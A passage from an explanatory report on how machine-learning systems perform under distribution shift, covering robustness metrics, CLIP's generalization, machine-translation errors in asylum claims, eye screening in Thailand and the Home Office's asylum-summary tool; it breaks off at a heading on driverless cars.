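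Wrong labels can also disrupt the linear relationship between the two scores. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the scores move in opposite directions. A model can match a wrong label by relying on an irrelevant detail of the example, which can make it less accurate when such details change. Wrong labels are common even in well-known datasets, so this is a realistic concern.

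Models with very broad training can take shortcuts too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large models that answer questions about pictures, using cases built around misleading associations. The best model it tested in mid-2025 was right 37.9% of the time. The cases were deliberately difficult, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy in ordinary use, but the result shows that training on a vast collection of pictures hadn't removed the problem.

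### Effective robustness

If accuracy on new data mostly follows accuracy on old data, a model can look more robust merely because it is better overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that allows for this. They fit a curve β through the scores of ordinary models, so that β gives the expected accuracy on new data for any accuracy on old data. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that curve:

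effective robustness = accuracy on new data − β(accuracy on old data)

They illustrate the need for it with two models. Model A's score falls from 80% to 75%, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. If ordinary models with the same starting scores fall to 68% and 80% respectively, A scores 7 points higher than expected and B scores 4 points lower.

A buyer should still choose B. Effective robustness helps researchers tell whether a training method does something that ordinary improvement doesn't, but like the earlier robustness score, it doesn't show which model is more useful.

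Taori and colleagues recognise this and add a second measure, relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on new data with a special training method minus its accuracy without it. A worthwhile method should score above zero on both measures. Training against attacks often failed this test. On video frames that people see as nearly identical, models trained this way were on average 6.7 points more accurate than expected from their accuracy on the original test data. But those based on ResNet-50, a standard network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than ResNet-50 without this training.

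Across 204 models and 213 test conditions, only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and it did not always help. Three of the most successful models trained this way beat expectations by 1.1 to 2.1 points on a remade ImageNet test or similar datasets. Another model, trained on the same 300 million pictures as one of those three, did slightly worse than expected.

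A model's resistance to artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, was at most a weak predictor of its performance on natural shifts. If a supplier has tested its model only on artificially blurred scans, the office learns little about how the model will handle a new dialect.

### Where "similar" ends

All of these comparisons depend on which data researchers count as new. This was easier to decide when models learned from a single dataset of modest size. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so researchers could treat drawings of the same objects as out-of-distribution. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web and did far better on drawings than models trained on ImageNet. This may be because it generalized better or just because its training data included many drawings.

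*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examines this question using LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. About 3.1% of the drawings in a standard test set of sketches had near copies in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training pictures. A version of CLIP trained on LAION was more accurate on sketches similar to its training pictures. It was right on 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in LAION and on up to 69% of those with a duplicate there.

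Next they removed 8.3 million pictures that were more similar to the test sketches than anything in ImageNet was, and trained the model again. Its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14%. Near copies therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

But the reduced collection still contained other drawings. A model tested on a sketch of a dog might have learned from sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to remove all "renditions", such as drawings and paintings. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand and trained software to separate renditions from photographs. At least 7.9% of the web collection, or 16 million pictures, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The collection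 from the 2023 experiment was still at least 6.4% renditions after close matches to several test sets had been removed.

When they trained CLIP on 57 million photographs alone, it did noticeably worse on renditions. They concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalization to new kinds of data. This fairly describes CLIP's skill with drawings, much of which came from training on drawings. The skill is still real for someone who only needs a model that can recognise drawings, but a buyer would be misled if they took the score on drawings as a sign that CLIP could handle another style missing from the web collection.

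The opposite mistake is to call data new when the training examples already surround them. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, tested models that predict the properties of materials. They held back all materials that contained a certain element, contained elements from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or had a certain crystal structure. Many of these seemingly severe tests turned out to involve only interpolation, because the held-back materials lay among the training examples in the respects that mattered for the prediction. A material with an unfamiliar element can behave much like one with a neighbouring element that was in the training data. Good results on such tests don't show that a model can cope with materials unlike those it was trained on.

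Under the formal definition of "out-of-distribution", two distributions are either the same or different, with no degrees of difference. Taken literally, the term covers nearly every deployment, because this month's clients never come from quite the same distribution as last year's. Freiesleben and Grote point out that confirming a match with statistical tests would take vast amounts of data, so developers mostly rely on what they know about the subject.

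The CLIP experiments better fit the view that difference from the training data is a matter of degree, since accuracy rose steadily with similarity to that data. Even picture styles have no exact boundaries. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues doubted that anyone could define exactly what counts as a sketch, and asked whether tattoos or small sketches on objects in photographs would qualify. The 2024 study separated pictures by how much fine texture they keep, but at the ordinary settings it still had to class about a quarter of the web pictures as "ambiguous".

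A measure of similarity depends on which features it compares, as the materials tests show. It also compares only inputs, so it can miss a change in what an input means. If clients change what they mean by the date "03/04", a new statement with that date is still identical to the old ones. Similarity is a rough guide to where errors are likely, but it does not measure how often they occur.

The office still has to decide which statements go to the machine. The most practical place to draw the line is where the office's test evidence ends, rather than where the training data end. If the supplier had built the machine on a language model trained on much of the web, the machine might translate Dari well, because Dari is a variety of Persian and the model would have learned from plenty of Persian. But the office would have no measured error rate for Dari until someone tested it.

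### Robustness as a conditional claim

The makers can support a claim of robustness in familiar conditions with one measured rate, but for changed conditions they have to state which changes the claim covers. For the office's machine, the claim could be that, as long as the statements are in Spanish or Pashto and are like those in the test, the share with a material error will be about 2% plus 0.18 points for every percentage point of Pashto. That condition covers the month when half the statements are in Pashto, and the office can check whether it still holds by having a translator review a few statements in each language.

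The claim doesn't cover Dari, so the office also needs to know what the machine does with a Dari statement. Two machines with identical scores in Spanish and Pashto could handle it differently. One might return fluent English with the wrong year of arrest, while the other might return nothing and pass the statement to a person. Neither has translated it correctly, but the office can correct the second failure.

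If human translators are as accurate in Dari as in the other two languages, passing the statement on is also cheaper unless the machine's error rate in Dari is below about 3%. Its error rate in Pashto, which its training data did include, is 20%.

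## Machine translation errors in asylum cases

Translation models usually return fluent English even when a text is unlike anything in their training data, so a reader who doesn't know the original language can't spot the errors. Translators who work with refugees have described such errors in real asylum claims, and they blame one for a refused claim. Experiments leave little doubt that translation gets worse on unfamiliar text. It is much less certain how often this harms asylum seekers, because most reported cases come from a few people and nobody has counted the rest.

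### Fluent English that ignores the original

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how far translation quality could fall with the systems of the time. They trained a German-to-English model on medical text alone and tested it on five kinds of text. They scored its translations with BLEU, which compares their words and short phrases with those in a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. They trained a second model on all five kinds to see how well a model could do when all of them were familiar.

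| Test text | BLEU after training on medical text only | BLEU after training on all five kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| Law | 25.3 | 62.3 |
| Software | 17.1 | 44.7 |
| Film subtitles | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Koran | 1.1 | 15.9 |

The medical model averaged 11.7 BLEU on the four unfamiliar kinds of text. Müller and colleagues take the second model's scores as evidence that those texts weren't harder in themselves. That is right for law, where the second model scored slightly higher than on medical text. But it scored below 20 on subtitles and the Koran even after training on them, so unfamiliarity can't be the only reason for the medical model's low scores on those two. They may be harder to translate, or they may allow many good translations that get low BLEU scores.

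One of the researchers then read 100 translations of each kind without knowing which system had produced them. On unfamiliar text, 35% were hallucinations, meaning that they read at least fairly well but didn't convey the meaning of the original. In one, the German for "But be subtle about it" was translated as a statement that "pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected" in patients with kidney problems. On medical text the rate was 2%, the same as for the human translations mixed in as a check. An older type of system, which pieced translations together from stored phrases, hallucinated in 4% of the unfamiliar sentences. Its English was clumsier, so a reader had more warning that something was wrong.

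The newer type makes these errors because it produces the translation piece by piece, basing each piece on both the source sentence and the English so far, with no requirement that every source word be translated. When the source is unlike the training data, it can have almost no effect on the output. The model then continues with whatever English usually comes next, which for this model was the language of medicine leaflets. Unknown words only partly explain the problem, because the software texts had about as many of them as the subtitles and the Koran but scored much higher.

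Müller and colleagues tried several remedies. The best one, training the model to recover the source sentence from its own translation, only reduced hallucinations on unfamiliar text from 35% to 29%.

Today's language models are trained on medical, legal and everyday text in all the major languages, so they are much less likely to encounter an unfamiliar subject. We can therefore infer little from the 2019 scores about how a current model handles German. The scores are more relevant to a language whose available text covers only a few subjects. Müller and colleagues also trained a model to translate German into Romansh, which has about 40,000 native speakers, using mostly legal text and government press releases. It scored 52.5 on similar text and 18.9 on blog posts.

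An asylum seeker's own account of an arrest is likely to be informal, closer to a blog post than to a press release. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) quotes Damian Harris-Hernandez of the Refugee Translation Project, who says that people writing personal statements by hand may not write well and may use idioms that make no sense literally. Muhammed Yaseen, a translator for Respond Crisis Translation, told the reporter that the tools he had tried couldn't translate certain military ranks or the words for some relatives in Dari dialects. Rank can be vital to the claim of a former soldier who fought alongside the Americans.

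### Languages with little training text

A low-resource language has little text available for training. For translation, the scarcest material is parallel text, the same content in two languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a system for 1,600 languages, found that quality rises with the amount of parallel text and improves clearly above about a million items, most of them single sentences. There is a smaller change at about 40,000 items, roughly a Bible plus one other source.

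For many languages the main parallel text is the Bible, which is poor training material for translating asylum statements because, as *Omnilingual MT* acknowledges, it covers few subjects in old and formal language. The thresholds also come from a test on Bible passages, so a language could pass them and still do badly on an account of a police raid. The amount of parallel text did not always predict the score. Some languages with almost none scored well, perhaps because they resemble a language with plenty of it, while a few with more than a million items scored badly, perhaps because the text was low in quality or narrow in range.

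Machine translation quality varies widely among languages labelled "low-resource". *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, June 2026) compared two West African languages by having speakers of each rate translations from English on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Hausa | Fongbe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.46 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.19 | 1.03 |
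| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.37 | 2.20 |

Adjovi and colleagues summarise the Hausa scores as 4.0 to 4.5, a range that excludes Gemini's. They call the Fongbe translations essentially unusable. The best model for Hausa scored close to the bottom of the scale for Fongbe, where the worst model for Hausa did best. A model's good result in one low-resource language is therefore no reason to trust it in another.

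The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The ratings cover only 50 sentences with three raters per language, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of more than two points for the first two models.

The number of sentences available doesn't explain the gap either. The collections that Adjovi and colleagues used held about 992,000 sentence pairs for Hausa and 915,000 for Fongbe. But of the 50 Fongbe pairs they checked, a third were religious, and some of the supposed Fongbe was Chinese or garbled characters. They also found that COMET, a widely used program for scoring translations, gave its highest score for Fongbe to a model that came last on measures of word overlap. A supplier's automatic scores may therefore be useless for the languages where a buyer most needs them.

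Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, looked for a cause inside the models. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qian and Scherrer counted how much of that vocabulary a sample of each language used:

token activation rate = different tokens used by the sample / all tokens in the vocabulary

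For Arabic in one model, the rate was 2,469 / 151,669, or about 1.6%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had especially low rates in nearly all the models, and translations involving them scored badly. Across the 22 language pairs, the rate correlated positively with translation quality in every model except one, with coefficients between 0.47 and 0.72.

A low rate is probably more a symptom than a cause, since developers with little Tamil text would end up with few Tamil tokens and a model that had learned little Tamil. Models that reason in writing before they answer wrote more when translating into low-rate languages, but this helped only some of them. The tests did not include Pashto or Dari.

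Results for spoken dialects of Arabic are more encouraging. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, found that most models translated dialect into good English. The models had more trouble writing dialect, and many produced standard Arabic instead, but even then they mostly kept the meaning. In a check of 100 sentences translated into Egyptian Arabic, four models scored between 93 and 96 out of 100 for accuracy, although their scores for sounding Egyptian ranged from 36 to 98. Jon and colleagues warn that the models may have seen the test sentences in training, so they could score lower on new sentences.

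The direction of translation matters in asylum work because the applicant's statement is translated into English, while notices and interview questions are translated into the applicant's language.

### What is known about Pashto and Dari

Pashto has far more speakers than Fongbe, but until recently researchers had little Pashto text to work with. In *PashtoCorp*, Rahman (2026) collected 1.25 billion words of Pashto, which he says 60 million people speak. By his count, this is 83 times the size of the largest earlier collection devoted to Pashto, which must have had about 15 million words. Commercial developers may hold more than that. Quality is also a problem. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some articles on the Pashto Wikipedia may be translations from English or other languages. Training on them gives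 a model fewer examples of how Pashto speakers write when they are not translating.

Most of the recent measurements are of skills related to translation. Rahman had Gemma-3n, a small Google model, answer multiple-choice questions about Pashto passages, and it got 64.6% right. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) gives speech-recognition error rates of 44.0% and 39.7% on two sets of recordings for SeamlessM4T v2, a speech-translation model without extra training in Pashto. These rates count wrong, missing and added words. At such rates, even an app that translates well would be working from a transcript full of errors if it had to transcribe the speech first.

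The closest figure for Dari is for Farsi, the Persian spoken in Iran. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), volunteers judged translations of English hospital instructions. Accuracy was 94% for Spanish, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. Google has changed its system since then, and the study tested translation from English, whereas asylum statements are translated into English.

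None of this shows how often a current model makes material errors when it translates Pashto or Dari statements into English. The published studies neither support nor contradict the legal-aid office's invented 20% figure for Pashto.

### The reported cases

In the best-known case, a Pashto-speaking woman told US officials in interviews that she had gone through a particular event alone, but her written application seemed to mention other people. A judge rejected her asylum claim over the discrepancy. In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we" in the written statement. Mirkhail later described the case to Rest of World.

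The news site Context collected more examples in 2023. Ariel Koren, who founded Respond Crisis Translation and once worked for Google Translate, said that machine translation had turned names into months of the year and that the group had "countless examples" of such errors. In another of Koren's cases, lawyers missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time.

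Context also interviewed a Brazilian man under the pseudonym Carlos, who spent six months in immigration detention in California. He can't read or write, so he dictated his asylum papers into a tablet with a translation app. His translator, Samara Zuza, said the papers that reached the court had the wrong city and state and reversed sentences. She thinks these mistakes led officials to reject the first attempts to get him released. He got out in May 2020, after he and Zuza had started working together.

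US immigration officers had instructions to use Google Translate when vetting applicants' social media accounts, according to a 2019 ProPublica investigation cited by both Rest of World and Context. Rest of World says the officers were vetting asylum applicants, while Context says they were vetting refugee applications, which in the United States are a separate procedure for people still abroad. In either case, social media posts are awkward for a translation model because they are full of slang, jokes and abbreviations.

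Google told Context that it tests each of its 133 languages to a high standard and that the service is free. OpenAI pointed to its rules at the time, which barred using its models for high-risk government decisions, including asylum decisions.

### Why a changed pronoun can matter

Asylum applicants often can't produce documents or witnesses for what happened to them. Officials and judges therefore compare each applicant's accounts with one another, and may take a contradiction as a sign of lying. A mistranslation can create a contradiction between two truthful accounts.

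The risk grows with the number of documents. Suppose a Pashto-speaking client of the legal-aid office has five documents in her file, the machine translated them all, and each has the usual 20% chance of a material error, independently of the others. Then

chance of at least one material error = 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 67%

At the human translators' rate of 1%, the chance of an error in at least one of the five documents is about 5%. Not every error contradicts something else in the file, so the chance of a false contradiction is lower than these figures. The errors also may not be independent. If the machine got the same date wrong in all five documents, the translations would agree with one another and contradict only what the client said in her interview.

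"We hid in the house" is good English, so someone who reads only English has no reason to question it, as they would a garbled sentence. The applicant may be unable to read the version filed in her name. Gabriel Nicholas, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Context that mistakes are very likely to go uncaught when the person speaks only one language.

### How strong the evidence is

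All the published evidence for the pronoun case comes from one article and one translator. The article doesn't name the tool, say who ran it or give the Pashto wording. *Incident 532*, the case's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists that article as its only report. The entry nevertheless names US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that runs asylum interviews, as the tool's alleged user. The applicant's own lawyer or a volunteer could equally have used it. An opinion piece from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites the case as an example of "systemic injustice" but adds no evidence.

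The story is believable because Mirkhail could read both versions and the error is ordinary. But confirming that the pronoun decided the case would require the court file.

Two figures of 40% also circulate, but neither is an error rate. Yaseen predicted to Rest of World that at least 40% of decisions on refugees' asylum applications would be incorrect if people relied on machines. Koren told Context that a translator in the group estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. This estimate is one person's recollection, and a problem can be much less serious than a wrong decision. Both figures come from the same organisation, and possibly from the same translator.

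Respond Crisis Translation offers human translation, so it has an interest in the comparison. People come to it when something has gone wrong, so even an accurate account of its cases can't show what share of machine translations fail. Aliya Bhatia, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Context that it was unclear how widely the US immigration system uses these tools, so the total number of machine translations is also unknown.

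The connection to distribution shift is an inference, because nobody has compared the training data of the tools in these cases with the statements they translated. If the tool in the pronoun case was trained on Pashto text much like the woman's statement, the error would show that the model was weak in Pashto, without any shift. It would be the kind of error the legal-aid office already expects in one Pashto statement out of five. If the tool was trained mostly on formal Pashto and she wrote in a colloquial or regional style, there would be a distribution shift. A program assigned the case to the database category "lack of capability or robustness", which covers both possibilities.

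Scarcity of text does not explain Carlos's case well, because there is plenty of text in Brazilian Portuguese. His errors more likely came from dictation, since the app had to recognise his speech before translating it. The app that kept breaking down would have been just as unreliable in any language.

### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Machine translation has continued to appear in US immigration cases. CalMatters (2025) reported on a deaf Mongolian man who had spent more than four months in a detention centre near San Diego without anyone who knew Mongolian Sign Language. According to a complaint filed on his behalf, officers interviewed him without an interpreter and tried to use Google Translate to ask whether he was afraid to return home. They recorded his sponsor as a daughter named Virginia Washington, but he has no daughter, and the sponsor is his sister, who lives in Virginia. A federal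 judge ordered the authorities to provide an interpreter and repeat his mental health assessment and the interview about his fear of return.

The complaint gives one side's version, and it isn't clear that the error about the daughter came from the software. The officers may have misunderstood him in some other way. The more basic mistake was to use a tool for written and spoken languages with a man who needed a sign language.

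A hearing in San Francisco in October 2025 shows how such stories can change in the retelling. Mission Local (2025), a local news site, reported that a volunteer lawyer used Google Translate, with help from a court observer who spoke a little Mandarin, to take down a Chinese man's emergency contacts before agents arrested him. The judge used a human interpreter on a video link to tell him about the coming arrest. Respond Crisis Translation's *Unlawful arrest of Chinese asylum seeker forced to rely on Google Translate* cites that article but says that the judge himself used machine translation because there was no interpreter. If Mission Local is right, the group that supplied most of the 2023 cases got an important fact wrong. Its other reports aren't necessarily wrong, but it would be better to check them against the documents.

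Machine translation is also disputed in state courts. According to Thomson Reuters, the Superior Court in Orange County, California, built its own translation tool, starting with Spanish and Vietnamese, and kept people involved in the process. LAFLA's *Advocates call on CA Judicial Council to suspend automated translations* (2026), a statement from a Los Angeles legal-aid organisation, reports that advocates asked California to stop using automated translation in its courts because, they say, it denies people meaningful access to justice.

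### A translated letter that nobody challenged for its translation

*AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes a British asylum appeal of October 5, 2026. A witness known as YR had written a letter to confirm that the appellant belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood in Egypt. The judge noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format", which looked like a chatbot's closing remark. YR had first said that his daughter translated the letter. When the judge asked about AI, YR explained that he had written it in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it, and then asked his daughter to compare the two versions.

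The judge thought it unfortunate that the appellant's solicitors had filed the letter without noticing. But Mr Lack didn't argue that YR's evidence deserved less weight because of the translation. He challenged it because YR had gone further than the appellant's own account of his involvement. The dispute was again about consistency, but this time nobody attributed the difference to machine translation.

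The case doesn't establish that courts will accept machine translation, because nobody argued the point and the judge didn't have to decide it. It does show that such a translation can be easier to defend when it can be checked against the original. YR's daughter could read both languages and the Arabic text still existed, so somebody could have checked if a mistranslated pronoun had been at issue.

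### When no interpreter is available

The strongest argument for machine translation is that many asylum seekers have no good alternative. *The Language of Record* (Everett, 2023) explains that applicants must bring an interpreter to US asylum interviews. Failing to do so can count as a delay caused by the applicant, who can eventually lose permission to work as a result. Mission Local found that professionals in San Francisco charge about $1,000 for such an interview and $20 to $50 a page for certified translations. Lawyers who take cases for free had waiting lists of six months or more. In one hearing, the court's remote service had no Kazakh interpreter, so a man from Kazakhstan went ahead in Russian, his second language.

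*Beyond translation*, a 2026 review of AI interpreting for patients, cites a finding that any language assistance improves understanding compared with improvised efforts. This finding may not apply to asylum cases, because a wrong sentence in an asylum statement stays in the file, whereas a patient who is confused by an instruction can ask again.

Machine translation is therefore best suited to messages that people can check or correct soon afterwards. The volunteer lawyer in San Francisco needed phone numbers and names within minutes, and could show them on the screen for the man to check. Reading official notices is another good use, at least in languages that the models handle well. Mission Local describes a Colombian, Felipe, who read about his asylum interview on an English-language government page, missed important details and turned up without an interpreter. With a Spanish machine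 translation of that page, he would probably have known to bring one.

The case for machine translation is much weaker for a sworn statement in Pashto. Filing a machine translation may still be right if the alternative is missing a deadline, particularly if the applicant keeps the original and the file records how the English was produced. Otherwise, the lack of a known error rate is a good reason to wait for a human translator, even though people make mistakes too. Wahida Noorzad, an Afghan lawyer in California, attended an interview in which her client's interpreter spoke a different dialect of Pashto and mistranslated the answers. Noorzad understood both languages, so she waved at the officer and told him he was getting the wrong answers.

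## Eye screening, interview summaries and driverless cars in use

Nobody has counted how often machine translation goes wrong in asylum cases. There are better figures for three other systems, which screen eyes in Thailand, summarise asylum interviews in Britain and drive cars in the United States. All three had good results before problems appeared, and unfamiliar inputs only partly explain those problems.

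### An eye-screening system that refused a fifth of its pictures

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but timely treatment often prevents that. Under a national programme in Thailand, nurses at local clinics photograph the eyes of people with diabetes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the routine before AI. A nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Some nurses were much better at assessing the photographs than others.

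Google built a system that could give the result while the patient was still at the clinic. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with the programme's human graders on 25,326 photographs. The system caught 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while the graders caught 74%. It raised false alarms on 4% of healthy cases, compared with 2% for the graders.

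All of those photographs were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge. Using only gradable photographs is a fair way to compare software with people, but it meant the test could not measure how often a busy clinic would produce a photograph the system couldn't use.

Beede and colleagues visited eleven clinics, where they observed and interviewed the nurses. Most clinics had no room that the nurses could darken. Pupils shrink in bright light, so parts of the photograph come out too dark. The system rejected any photograph below a set quality, and in its first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838, or 21%.

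Under the study's rules, a patient whose picture the system refused had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. That was hard for people who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Nurses were frustrated too, because they could sometimes read a picture that the system had refused, and they spent time on retakes while the queue grew. Slow internet connections delayed the pictures that were good enough.

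The share of patients affected may have been higher than 21%, because each patient has two eyes to photograph. If one refused picture was enough for a referral, and bad pictures occurred independently, about 38% of patients would have had at least one (1 − 0.79²). If a bad picture of one eye always meant a bad picture of the other, as it might in a bright room, the share would have been 21%.

Rejecting a dark photo is safer than guessing, because a patient wrongly given the all-clear could lose her sight, and the system's impressive test results applied only to clear photos. But the rejections made the system less useful. For some patients it was probably worse than the old routine, in which an ophthalmologist might have been able to read the same dark photo without the patient having to travel.

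According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Google dropped the automatic referral during the research and instead had eye specialists review the refused pictures alongside the patient's medical records. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey, but it also gave the specialists back some of the work the system was supposed to do for them.

The system itself remained accurate. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a trial in the same national programme that ran from December 2018 to March 2020. Among 7,651 patients, the system was right 94.7% of the time about whether the disease threatened a patient's sight. It caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the Thai retina specialists who double-checked every picture caught 84.8%. A commentary on the trial, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, accepts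 that the data support the system's robustness but leaves open how it affects care, for example whether patients who get an instant result are more likely to go to their follow-up appointment.

The trial referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%. That total combines patients who had signs of disease, poor eyesight or unusable pictures, so it can't show whether the refusals became less common.

The 2019 test therefore predicted accuracy on clear pictures fairly well, but it didn't measure how many pictures would be clear. That depended on the lighting in most of the clinics, where a curtain might have helped more than a better model.

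### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides asylum claims. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to summarise the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages, for the official deciding the claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of the tool that ran between May and October 2024.

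Officials who used the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less on a transcript than a comparison group, according to the officials' own logs. That implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Reviewers who sampled the decisions found about the same proportion sound in both groups, and traced none of the unsound ones to the tool. Of the 26 officials who answered a survey, 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought the summaries gave the right amount of information.

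Technical specialists read each summary before any official in the pilot saw it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete. The time saving and the reassuring result on decisions therefore apply to the tool combined with specialist checking, and the pilot couldn't show what officials would do with a bad summary.

The tool went live on April 27, 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Norris (2026). In another answer published the same day, Norris described it as "not yet fully operational". The main source on its use after launch is *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. The group found that the error rate was higher in live sampling than in the pilot, and that Home Office specialists had checked only 0.3% of the summaries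 produced between April and July.

The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes figures from the full report. Of 203 summaries, 22% failed a first review. Specialists then gave 56 summaries a second review, and 30 failed. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, gives the first-review counts as 45 failures and 139 passes, which leaves 19 summaries with no stated result.

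The 0.3% is a rough estimate because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. It is based on about 70,000 summaries, or four months of cases at an average of 17,515 a month. But the tool was live for only a little over three of those months, and using three months' cases would raise the share checked to about 0.4%.

Checking a small share of summaries can still give a decent estimate of the failure rate. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the failure rate at first review has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, and that margin would hardly change if the tool had produced ten times as many summaries. The small share matters because more than 99% of summaries in live use reach officials unchecked, whereas checking in the pilot kept bad summaries away from them.

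### Why the failure rate may have risen

The tool may have performed badly on unfamiliar interviews after the rollout, but the figures don't prove it, because the pilot and the live checks differed in too many other ways.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live checks, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Officials in two units | All asylum caseworkers |
| Summaries checked | All of them | 203 |
| Grounds for failing a summary | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for orientation, or a score of 2 or below for consistency |
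| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% at second review |

The 15% is the 30 second-review failures as a share of all 203. Chance can't explain a rise from 9% to 22%, but it could just about explain a rise from 9% to 15%. If the pilot's specialists read about 334 summaries, the number of cases that officials logged with the tool, a gap that large would appear about one time in twenty even if nothing had really changed. Both calculations are valid only if the sample was random. Open Rights Group calls the checks "dip sampling", which only means picking out some cases to look at. If specialists picked cases where they expected problems, they would have found more failures than in a random sample.

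The marking also changed. Under the Home Office's rule for the live checks, which Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if it doesn't help the reader get oriented in a case or if it scores badly for consistency with the facts. Summaries also get a relevance score, which covers whether they left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail a summary by itself. The pilot removed summaries with missing information. The live rule is therefore looser about omissions and stricter about usefulness, and outsiders can't tell which difference matters more.

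The 9% may never have been the national rate. The Home Office chose the two pilot units because they were available, and it warns in its evaluation that they may not be typical. If they handled simpler claims, the national rate could have been 22% all along. The pilot's interviews would then have differed from those in general use, but nothing need have changed between 2024 and 2026. That difference would not show how closely asylum interviews resemble the text the language model was trained on. Open Rights Group identifies that model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The Home Office may also have changed the model's instructions since the pilot.

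Specialists could settle much of this by using the 2026 form to mark the pilot's summaries, including the ones they removed. If about 22% of those also failed, the new marking would explain the rise. If about 9% failed, the interviews, the sampling or the tool must have changed.

### Whether officials still read the transcript

The Home Office says the tool is only an aid. According to Norris, officials can't use it to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding. Regular quality checks cover whether an official considered every document in a case. On error rates, Norris pointed to the pilot, in which specialists reviewed every summary before use.

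If officials read everything, a bad summary is mostly a nuisance, since they can correct it from the transcript. Illingworth doubts that they do. The 23 minutes were minutes of reading the transcript, so on this argument the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That is slightly overstated, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping any of it. The pilot's logs recorded time but not attention, so we can't tell from them whether officials read faster or skipped parts.

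Under a version of the legal-aid office's cost rule, if the tool saves 23 minutes a case and 22% of its summaries fail, it breaks even when the average failed summary does harm worth about 105 minutes of an official's time (23 / 0.22). At a 15% failure rate, the break-even point is about 155 minutes. An official who notices a mistake and goes back to the transcript loses far less time than that. A wrong refusal that ends in an appeal takes up far more, even without counting the harm to the applicant. The tool's value therefore depends on how often officials catch the failures, and nobody has published that rate.

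The applicant is the person most likely to notice that a summary has left out something important. Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth reports that they never see the summary, and a minister confirmed in August that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell them about the AI. Officials can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, but it received only seven reports in four months, whereas specialists found 45 failures in just 203 summaries. Either most officials don't notice the failures or they don't report them.

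Open Rights Group also found that, since April, the monthly number of initial asylum decisions had been about 42% lower than in the same months of 2025. This weakens the claim that the tool has made the system faster, but it isn't good evidence that the tool slowed it down, because staffing, policy and the mix of claims also affect the number.

### Driverless cars and closed lanes

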